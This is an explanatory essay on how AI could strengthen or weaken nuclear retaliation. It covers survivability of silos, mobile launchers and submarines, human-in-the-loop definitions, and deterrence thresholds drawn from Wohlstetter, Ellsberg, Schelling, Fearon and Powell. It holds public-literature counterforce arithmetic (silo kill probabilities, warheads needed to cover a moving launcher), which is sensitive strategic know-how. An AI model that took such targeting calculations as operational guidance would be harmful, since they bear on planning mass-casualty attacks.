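# How AI affects nuclear retaliation and the decision to strike first

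## First strikes, retaliation and what AI might change

A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's means of retaliation before the opponent can use them. Its targets are missiles, submarines, bombers and the command posts that direct them. Strategists call this counterforce targeting, as distinct from attacks on cities. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. The prospect of a second strike is the main reason to think no sane government would try a first one. Artificial intelligence could strengthen or weaken that prospect, because the same advances that help a government find and disable an enemy's weapons may also help it hide and protect its own.

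Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the logic of deterrence on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A state deters an adversary by making it expect either to fail or to lose more than it gains. If a state can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, attacking it first is suicidal. States remain rivals, but this threat of retaliation limits what strong states can demand. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If AI took that option away from weaker states, the strongest state could coerce them far more freely.

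A would-be attacker must judge the probability that the other side would answer a first strike with damage the attacker finds unacceptable. This retaliation probability, r, need not be 1 to deter an attack, and how high it must be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even if war looks likely.

### Why survival counts for more than warheads

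*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, argued that a few hydrogen bombs might not deter an attack, though many commentators in the 1950s assumed they would deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and a United States with ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. Any bomber already in the air would then have to get past alert air defences.

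The error was to count the warheads each side owned rather than those it would have left after a first strike. A force of 1,000 warheads can retaliate with only ten if 1 per cent survive, while a force of 50 can retaliate with forty if 80 per cent survive. Totals still matter somewhat because an attacker with more warheads can aim several at each target, a point Wohlstetter criticised Rovere for ignoring.

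Britain is the clearest present-day example of a country that relies on hiding its weapons to be able to retaliate. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that Britain has about 225 warheads, against 4,400 for Russia. Britain keeps one submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 of those warheads aboard. As long as nobody can find that submarine, the other 185 matter little to whether Britain can retaliate. China has about 620 warheads, but the chapter estimates that perhaps 34 are with operational forces. The rest are in storage and can't be used to retaliate until crews fit them to missiles.

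### Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. Silos cannot move, so they are protected by their strength and by the number of separate targets an attacker would have to hit. That protection weakened once missiles could carry several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, according to Kristensen and Korda, which gives the silos' owner a reason to fire early in a crisis. For this reason, Russia and the United States have for decades kept missiles on high alert so that they can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The US Department of Defense believes that China is moving towards the same posture.

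Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire a missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. Crews can park them in tunnels, under bridges or under netting, and drive them at night or under cloud cover. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none. Winter-Levy attributes this to politics, arguing that Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

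Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply a lower usual American load of 80 to 100, with four or five warheads on each of 20 missiles. Even at that load, an attacker that missed one submarine would leave its opponent able to retaliate.

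Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that about 4 per cent of the American bomber force was always airborne in the 1950s, though people at the time widely believed it was a third.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. They have become harder to check because the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, ending the official declarations made under it.

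| State | Warheads in stockpile | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 intercontinental, in silos and on trucks | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 intercontinental, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 775, in silos and on trucks | 6 | 20 bombers |
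| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 88 | 4, of which 3 may be operational | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 5, with cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | about 60 | several types, total unknown | none operational | none listed |

Because of these differences, AI will not affect all nine states in the same way. A better way of finding missile trucks would seriously threaten North Korea's ability to retaliate but make no difference to Britain's. Britain would instead be threatened by a better way of finding submarines, which would not affect North Korea.

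### Preemptive and preventive strikes

Governments might strike first for two reasons. A government launches a preemptive strike when it believes its opponent is about to attack. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai. A government launches a preventive strike when no attack is near but it expects the opponent to be stronger or more dangerous later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started up. Both attacks were conventional. Historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking, so whether a strike is called preemptive or preventive depends heavily on what the attacker believed at the time.

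AI could strengthen the motive for either preemption or prevention. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one route to preemption, in which states that fear their weapons have become easier to find move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. A preventive strike would start from a forecast, for example that a rival's lead in AI will soon make the rival unstoppable.

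### Automation, machine learning and the human in the loop

"AI" is a loose term. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) applies it to computer systems designed to perform the cognitive functions of the human mind, and lists machine learning as one kind. Much of what people fear about machines and nuclear weapons involves rule-based automation, an older and simpler technology in which engineers write down in advance what the machine will do under each condition. Examples include defences that fire automatically at incoming shells and Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death.

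With machine learning, engineers give the system examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of missile trucks, and adjust it until it sorts new photographs correctly, rather than writing the rule themselves. A written rule can fail because it still applies in situations its author never imagined, while a learned system is only as good as its examples, and there are very few examples of nuclear crises. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies points out that developers may have to supplement them with simulations and wargames, and that rival militaries have an incentive to corrupt the data.

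A separate matter is what the person does. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups, and later writers such as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still cite its definitions:

- Human in the loop: a person must approve each use of the weapon before it happens.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it.
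- Human out of the loop: once switched on, the machine can act without approval or timely intervention.

The border between the last two is blurry. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it is only nominal. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states have no shared understanding of "in the loop" or "on the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks on putting the "human in the loop" principle into practice.

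Whether a military system uses AI is separate from whether a human controls it. A tripwire bomb has no human in the loop and uses no AI, while a machine-learning system that marks possible launchers on a photograph for an analyst to check leaves people in charge of every shot. At present, most AI in nuclear command and control (the sensors, people, procedures and communications through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use) seems to do support work. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly handles maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, not targeting or launch authority. Because of heavy secrecy, outsiders can only make assumptions about this.

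### Two opposed claims

One view is that AI will make retaliation more likely. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", which would help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Russia and China could also use networks of underwater sensors to guard the waters near home where their submarines patrol. The *Introduction* argues that good cyber defence can keep command networks working in a crisis, and that machine learning may help leaders pick out real signals from noise.

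Automated launch is the most contentious part of the optimistic case, and one can reject it while accepting the rest. If an attacker could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders or cutting a few cables, a machine that fires anyway would remove that incentive to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, quote Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system "based on artificial intelligence" to preserve its deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars go that far, and critics argue that such automation would make nuclear war more likely.

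The opposite view is that AI will make retaliation less likely. Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could prevent it: destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the command network so that no order goes out, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launches. AI might help with each. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than analysts can digest, and AI could search it for mobile launchers, shrinking the area an attacker has to bombard. At sea, software could combine faint traces of submarines from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites. AI could also strengthen cyber attacks and help missile defences tell real warheads from decoys, which today are much cheaper to build than interceptors.

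Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the strongest version of this argument, that a large enough lead in AI could undo the near-certainty of retaliation that has held back the great powers since the late 1950s. The *Introduction* adds a less obvious worry, that a victim might hesitate to use nuclear weapons first if the attacker had disabled its nuclear force with only conventional or cyber weapons. In that case, r would fall even though some of the victim's missiles were still intact.

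Much of the disagreement is about speed. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold, because an attacker has to find all of the defender's nuclear weapons at the same moment with a plan it could never rehearse, while the defender can respond with measures as cheap as netting over roads. That argument assumes the defender has time to respond, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast jump in AI capability could change the calculation. Even then, someone would have to trust the AI's result. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would probably have some doubts, and those doubts can deter a first strike even if the system is right.

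### Four steps from attack to retaliation

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear, from affordable and accident-free operation in peacetime to destroying a target that may have shelters. Four steps cover the part between the first strike and the reply:

1. Some weapons survive the attack.
2. An order to use them reaches the people or machines that control them.
3. They are launched.
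4. Enough warheads get past the defences and reach their targets.

Retaliation fails if any one of these steps fails completely, so surviving missiles are not enough. On the second step, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* pointed out that the system of control has to survive the attack it is meant to deter.

The steps also affect one another. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack that only delays the order to retaliate may give the attacker time to hunt down more launchers, so partial success at the second step can add to success at the first. American missile interceptors would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would fail against a barrage, so they are more useful to an attacker when fewer weapons survive the first strike.

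Automated launch helps only with the second and third steps, since it cannot fire missiles that the attack has already destroyed. It also makes Wohlstetter's peacetime hurdle harder to clear, because a system that needs no human approval must never launch on a false alarm.

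## How likely must retaliation be to deter a first strike?

Suppose a government is considering a first strike. If the strike disarms the opponent completely, the government gains G, perhaps a free hand in a disputed region. If the opponent retaliates, which happens with probability r, the government loses D. The expected value of striking is therefore (1 − r)G − rD.

Waiting is a gamble too. Let p be the chance, in the government's own estimation, that the opponent will attack if it waits, and let L be the loss from that attack. If no attack comes, the status quo continues and counts as zero, so waiting has an expected value of −pL. Striking pays only when (1 − r)G − rD is greater than −pL, which rearranges to:

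r < (G + pL) / (G + D)

The right-hand side is the threshold above which the probability of retaliation deters the strike. Suppose G is 10, while D and L are both 1,000, because the harm from a nuclear attack far exceeds the value of any disputed region. In calm times p is 0 and the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If the government comes to believe during a crisis that the opponent is as likely as not to attack, p rises to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 510/1,010, or about 50 per cent. Deterrence then requires a retaliation probability about fifty times as high, even though the opponent's weapons have not changed.

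A force can therefore deter a preventive strike but fail to deter a preemptive one. A force with a 30 per cent chance of retaliating, for example, should deter a government that expects no attack and only wants to be rid of a rival, but not one that sees an even chance of being attacked. In a crisis, the motive for striking is almost entirely fear, so the size of the gain, G, barely matters. Doubling G to 20 raises the threshold in calm times from 1 to 2 per cent, but raises the crisis threshold by only half a percentage point.

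Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the same comparison in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) to ask how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk". In the notation used here, it is (r(G + D) − G) / L. If r is 90 per cent, the critical risk is also about 90 per cent, so the government would have to be nearly sure of an attack before striking. If r is 5 per cent, the critical risk is about 4 per cent, and a false alarm from a faulty radar might be enough to prompt a strike. Ellsberg worried that if American forces were vulnerable enough, the Soviet Union might rationally attack on the kind of ambiguous signal that every warning system produces from time to time.

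He used the formula to criticise a popular proposal of the day to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed these missiles on the ground, so they would have done little to raise r or D. But they would have raised L a good deal, because an American first strike could have used all of them. If L doubles, the critical risk halves. The missiles would also have given Moscow more reason to expect an American attack, since they were useful only for striking first. Submarines, by contrast, make retaliation more certain without adding much to the owner's ability to strike first.

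### Why even a low threshold is hard to guarantee

Wohlstetter's ten sheltered bombers would fall short of even a 1 per cent threshold, because their chance of survival is one in a million, which is ten thousand times lower.

The attacker can study the defender's performance at every hurdle between peacetime and retaliation, then choose the day and hour when the defender looks weakest. Destroying the defender's forces may also cost less than fielding them. Wohlstetter compared a squadron of heavy bombers, which cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, with the $16 million missile that could destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so buying more bombers and bases would not solve the problem.

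Measures that solved one problem for a retaliatory force often made another worse. Submarines could hide, but orders might not reach them. Small missiles were easy to disperse and shelter but could carry fewer decoys to get past enemy defences.

Wohlstetter also questioned D and the cost of waiting, arguing that "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks". The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well, so its leaders might not regard a feeble retaliation as the end of their country. They might also think waiting dangerous if, for example, they faced defeat in a regional war or a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe.

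Wohlstetter's numbers date from a time when nuclear forces relied on bombers parked on known airfields. Submarines at sea have since raised r far above 1 per cent for the countries that operate them well. His argument still matters because this improvement came from new technology, and further advances could in principle reverse it.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far p has been one government's estimate. But the opponent is making the same calculation, and its decision depends partly on what it expects the first government to do. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), working at RAND, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational adversaries could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The argument is best known as a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

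Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or if he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. It seems that a small temptation to shoot could grow with each step of this reasoning until one of them fires.

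Schelling modelled this mathematically and did not find the spiral. In one version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, both should hold their fire, but if it is 80 per cent, both should attack. The switch comes abruptly at 50 per cent. War is certain above that point, but below it each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack, so fear of the other's fear does not make an attack more likely. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) likewise studies games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage.

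Schelling found two assumptions that bring the spiral back. The first is that people act on fear rather than calculation. If being frightened simply makes a person more likely to shoot, each person's fear increases the other's. The second is that warning systems are imperfect, which can produce the spiral even when people calculate calmly.

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given amount of money, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. The other side notices the increased danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, which increases the danger again. Both governments end up less safe, even though each is acting reasonably. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, the two sides would do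 better to agree to have no warning systems. Such agreements are hard to enforce because outsiders can't inspect how much evidence a commander will demand in a future emergency, and a detection threshold set in software would be no easier to inspect.

Schelling's remedy was to protect the weapons. If each side is confident that its forces will survive, it can wait to see whether an alarm is false. Schelling accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that a weapon that can kill civilians but cannot hit the other side's missiles and bombers is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. Threats alone are not enough. In the formula, more frightening threats raise D, but they also raise p if they convince the opponent that war is coming anyway. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to attack an opponent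 who complies.

This fear has rarely started wars, according to a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter cited in a Carnegie Council essay. He found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay attributes this to the fact that governments can rarely tell whether an opponent is preparing for attack or defence, which means that p in the rule is seldom very high.

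Even the First World War is a doubtful example of a war caused by first-strike advantages. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) accepts that European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. But they had held the same views, with the same armies, through years of peace, and the advantage did not worry them until late in the July crisis. Fearon concludes that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle and seldom cause wars by themselves. That is mildly reassuring, though we can't learn much from conventional wars about how leaders would act if they had ten minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

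### Using weapons before losing them

A small nuclear state whose weapons would not survive an attack may have reason to fire early and on a large scale, before a stronger enemy destroys its arsenal. Analysts call this problem "use them or lose them". *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D'Ambruoso, 2023) summarises the concern, which the political scientist Vipin Narang has raised about North Korea.

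A North Korean first strike could not disarm the United States, so r is close to 1 and G hardly matters. Under the rule, striking first then makes sense only if pL is greater than D, meaning that North Korea expects to lose more by waiting than by firing and suffering the American response. The prospect of losing its weapons isn't enough to meet that condition, because a missile destroyed in its tunnel is no worse for North Korea than one fired to no purpose. Firing early has to achieve something, such as wrecking the ports and airfields an invasion would depend on, or shocking the attacker into stopping. But if the leaders believe they will die either way, D and L are about the same to them, and a slim chance of stopping the attack could be enough.

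The stronger side has to worry about this too. If American planners think North Korea will fire early, their own p rises, which gives them a stronger reason to strike and so justifies North Korea's fear. AI could add to this by making one country much better at finding another's missile trucks. The searching country would then face a lower chance of retaliation, and the trucks' owner would be more likely to fire in a crisis. Both changes make a first strike look better, and the second would occur even if the search system worked much less well than the owner feared.

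D'Ambruoso thinks alarm about vulnerable arsenals is overdone, because the United States has not pressed its advantage against North Korea and most leaders do not seem to believe that anyone can win a nuclear war. These points are fair, but in calm times a retaliation probability of a few per cent is enough to deter, so American restraint in peacetime is to be expected even if North Korea's arsenal is very vulnerable. That restraint is weak evidence of what either side would do if war seemed hours away.

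### Preventive strikes and promises that cannot bind

A declining state may want to attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. This is puzzling at first, because war is expensive and both sides should therefore prefer some deal to fighting, such as a promise by the rising state to keep its demands modest.

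Nobody can enforce the promise. Both states know that once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to demand more and the declining state will have to agree. The most the rising state can offer today is everything now in dispute, which may not make up for years of worse terms later. This problem arises even though Fearon's two states agree about who is stronger and know each other's motives perfectly.

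In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and the pressure a stronger Russia would put on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Germany's fear of a Russia that couldn't bind itself made German leaders more willing to risk war. Fearon doesn't think it caused the war on its own, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

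*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition under which a declining state attacks a rising one. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the disputed value that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no shift is enough, because the chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points.

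Powell shows that preemption works in much the same way. A government that decides to keep talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. In each case, the shift matters because it is large and fast. A slow shift leaves time for a series of small concessions that keep both sides from fighting.

Nuclear retaliation could destroy far more than the two sides were disputing, so on Powell's condition no shift in power justifies a preventive war against an opponent that is sure to retaliate. If the declining state thinks it can disarm its opponent, it expects less destruction, and a shift in power could again justify war. A rapid advance in AI could both shift power suddenly and make a disarming strike possible, but the leading state may gain the means to strike while the lagging state has the motive.

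The threshold formula can include this motive if the expected cost of decline replaces pL. If decline would cost 100, ten times the original prize, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, and the force with a 30 per cent chance of retaliating still deters. The attacker would strike despite that force only if it expected decline to cost more than about 293, nearly a third of the cost of suffering a nuclear attack. Few territorial disputes could cost that much, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the loser of a race to advanced AI forfeits its sovereignty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the same race.

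Preventive motives are common in the historical record. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars and estimates that 29 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive, or between 19 and 33 per cent depending on the definitions. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. These claims differ widely because they depend heavily on how one interprets the motives of people who usually had several.

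### Damage limitation

The worked example assumed that retaliation would do as much damage as an enemy first strike, with both D and L at 1,000. Usually it would do less, because a first strike that fails to destroy every enemy weapon may still destroy most of them, and D depends on how many are left. Damage limitation is the argument that a government that expects nuclear war should strike first to reduce the damage it suffers, even if some retaliation is certain.

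The table shows how the threshold changes if striking first would halve the damage. G is still 10 and L is still 1,000.

| Believed chance of enemy attack (p) | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | none: striking pays even if retaliation is certain |

Halving the damage makes almost no difference in calm times but can remove deterrence altogether in a severe crisis. Once p is greater than D/L, no probability of retaliation is high enough to deter a first strike, which becomes what Powell's 1989 article calls the "least of evils".

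A government can lower D by destroying more of the enemy's weapons, intercepting what the enemy launches or sheltering its own people. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. It would take about 60 if the city had strong blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock. RAND's 1959 paper on the American military posture raised the question of whether a guarantee of ten million Russian dead would be enough to deter.

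Whether damage limitation makes sense depends largely on how leaders regard losses on this scale. One view is that additional losses stop mattering beyond some point, because a country that has lost its ten largest cities is ruined, and its leaders would not start a war to avoid losing twenty. On that view, D and L are effectively equal, and the middle column of the table applies. The opposing view is that tens of millions of lives matter a great deal, and a government truly convinced war is coming has a duty to save them. I find it hard to dismiss either view, and a leader could easily hold the first in peacetime and the second in a crisis.

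Preparations to limit damage can also look like preparations to attack. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* calculates each side's penalty for striking second, which is the extra damage it suffers by letting the enemy go first (L minus D in the notation used here), and multiplies the two penalties to measure instability. The multiplication reflects Schelling's point that fear is most dangerous when both sides have cause for it. But if AI allowed one country to blunt its rival's retaliation while the rival gained no such ability, the product would be zero, indicating perfect stability, even though the leading country would have a reason to strike in any serious crisis.

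Ellsberg mentioned a possible answer to damage limitation in a footnote. The defender could threaten to destroy the attacker's cities if the attacker struck first, while planning to spare cities if war began in any other way. That would make D larger than L. If D is 1,000 and L is 400, a retaliation probability above about 41 per cent deters even a government that is certain the enemy is about to attack. The attacker must believe, however, that the defender would keep to this distinction in the middle of a nuclear war.

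### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a government can only strike or wait, but in a real crisis it could also make a concession. If conceding meant a loss of 100 but removed the danger of attack, the government should compare striking with conceding, and the threshold would fall from about 50 per cent back to 11 per cent. Schelling similarly said that an enemy "must be left some tolerable recourse". A retaliatory force therefore deters better when its owner also offers the opponent a way out.

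Leaders may not compare expected values at all. Ellsberg warned that they might act on impulse, that subordinates might act without authority, and that outsiders might have misjudged how the other side saw its gains and losses. He therefore cared about how much worse striking looked than waiting, as well as whether it looked worse. In the calm version of the example, with r at 1 per cent, striking is worse by only 0.1, so a small error could reverse the decision. A state that aims only to clear the threshold is therefore relying on its opponent to calculate correctly. With r at 90 per cent, striking is worse by 899.

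The expected-value calculation could also understate leaders' caution. Many leaders would refuse a 1 per cent chance of losing their capital for any prize on offer, even if the expected value favoured striking. They can also only estimate r, which gives them another reason to hold back. China has long relied on this first-strike uncertainty.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the only atomic bombs and could expect to lose that monopoly, which is close to the ideal case for a preventive strike, but it did not attack. The Soviet army's ability to overrun much of Western Europe partly explains this, since it meant that D was not zero. But *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that preventive war was never seriously considered, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

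That aversion belongs in the calculation, along with any other harm an attacker would suffer whether or not anyone retaliated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the political, economic and social consequences of using nuclear weapons even against a country that has none, and the argument that a worldwide taboo forbids it. Call the total harm T. The threshold becomes (G + pL − T) / (G + D). If T is 20, twice the prize, the threshold in calm times falls below zero, so a government should not strike even if retaliation is impossible. When p is 0.5, the same T lowers the threshold only from about 50 per cent to 49. So the taboo may strongly restrain preventive strikes but have almost no effect on preemptive ones. It would also restrain an attacker less if AI made it possible to disarm a nuclear power with conventional or cyber weapons, because using those would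 not break the taboo.

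## Estimating how many land-based missiles survive

Satellites will already have found every silo, so a silo's survival depends mainly on how accurately and reliably the attacker's warheads arrive. The standard formula for the chance that one working warhead destroys one silo is:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

A warhead's lethal radius is the distance within which its explosion would destroy a silo. Its median miss distance is the distance from the target within which half of such warheads land. If the two are equal, the warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If the lethal radius is twice the median miss distance, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

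Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, so doubling the ratio of lethal radius to miss distance requires either halving the miss distance or using a warhead eight times as powerful.

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 300 silos, and each warhead's lethal radius is twice its median miss distance. If every missile works, a silo has about a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving both warheads, so about one silo is left. But some missiles break down on launch or in flight. If a fifth of them do, each warhead has a 75 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and about 19 silos survive.

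| Warheads per silo | Silos left if no missile fails | Silos left if 20% fail | Silos left if 20% fail but none miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

At this level of accuracy, more silos survive because warheads break down than because they miss. Firing two warheads that never missed at each silo would still leave 12 silos, while firing three ordinary warheads at each would leave five. The figures assume that failures are independent and that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. A government that launches on warning would try to fire its missiles before then.

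*The New Era of Counterforce*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), makes the best-known argument that silos no longer protect missiles. It argues that greater accuracy has undermined hardening and that better sensors are undermining concealment. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. In the formula, that change requires the ratio to rise from about 0.37 to 1.8, so a fivefold improvement in accuracy would be enough even with the same warhead.

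Accuracy also removed an old obstacle called fratricide, in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next one aimed at the same silo. As Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, if warheads almost never miss, the first one to explode destroys the silo, so it doesn't matter what happens to the second. If the first malfunctions, there is no explosion to interfere with the second. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid most fallout. An attack with them would kill far fewer civilians, which might make a first strike more tempting.

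China's silos look especially vulnerable. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), models an accurate American nuclear strike and finds that China should not expect any of its silos to survive one today. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, it should expect no more than two or three missiles to survive, according to the model.

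AI adds little to an attack on silos, because the attacker already knows where they are and has accurate missiles. It could help much more against mobile missiles. China seems to be adding to what an attacker must watch. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images of a large network of military sites around the silos. If missile trucks can use the launch pads, destroying every silo would still leave the trucks.

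### How quickly a missile truck gets lost

Missile trucks are much easier to destroy than silos, but the attacker has to know where they are when the warhead lands. If a truck can drive at 60 km/h in any direction, ten minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of π × 10², or about 314 km². Halving the delay to five minutes cuts the area to attack to a quarter, about 79 km², because the area grows with the square of the time.

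The missile's flight time is a large part of that delay. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. Even if a satellite located the truck at the moment of launch, 30 minutes later the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 km². If each warhead destroyed every truck within 3 km, covering that area would take at least 100 warheads.

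Real trucks mostly stay on roads. On a single road, a truck could be anywhere along a 60 km stretch after 30 minutes, and ten such warheads would cover it. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that it would take up to a dozen warheads to destroy a truck confined to one road, and at least several dozen to destroy one that can choose among roads or drive off them. At three dozen each, destroying 100 trucks would take 3,600 warheads, nearly the entire American stockpile of 3,700.

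Suppose analysts need ten minutes to find a truck in a satellite image, and the attacking missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. The truck has 40 minutes to move and could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 km². AI that made the analysis instantaneous would cut that area to 2,800 km², which is still far too much for a few warheads to cover.

An attacker could do better by sending missiles new target locations in flight. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not given its nuclear missiles receivers for such updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missiles also release their warheads about ten minutes after launch, and the warheads can't manoeuvre after that. An attacker would therefore need new missiles as well as better software, or weapons close enough to arrive within minutes.

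### What machine learning adds to the search

*Sensing the Threat 2026*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, describes two functions of image-recognition software as mature. In change detection, software compares new images of a wide area with older ones and flags differences, such as fresh tracks outside a tunnel. In persistent monitoring, it follows particular vehicles or launchers from image to image. SCSP says that American intelligence agencies still rely mostly on people for this work, so some of the improvement could come from using existing tools.

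Even a very good classifier is unreliable when targets are rare. Fetter and Sankaran note that software that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for missile launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This would happen if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher.

Combining several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, can remove most of these errors. Suppose a second sensor, such as a radio receiver, has the same error rate as the camera, and the software reports a launcher only if both agree. If their errors are independent, there is only one false target for every hundred real ones. But the attacker will miss more launchers, because if each sensor spots 90 per cent of them, both will spot only 81 per cent. Good camouflage might also fool both sensors at once.

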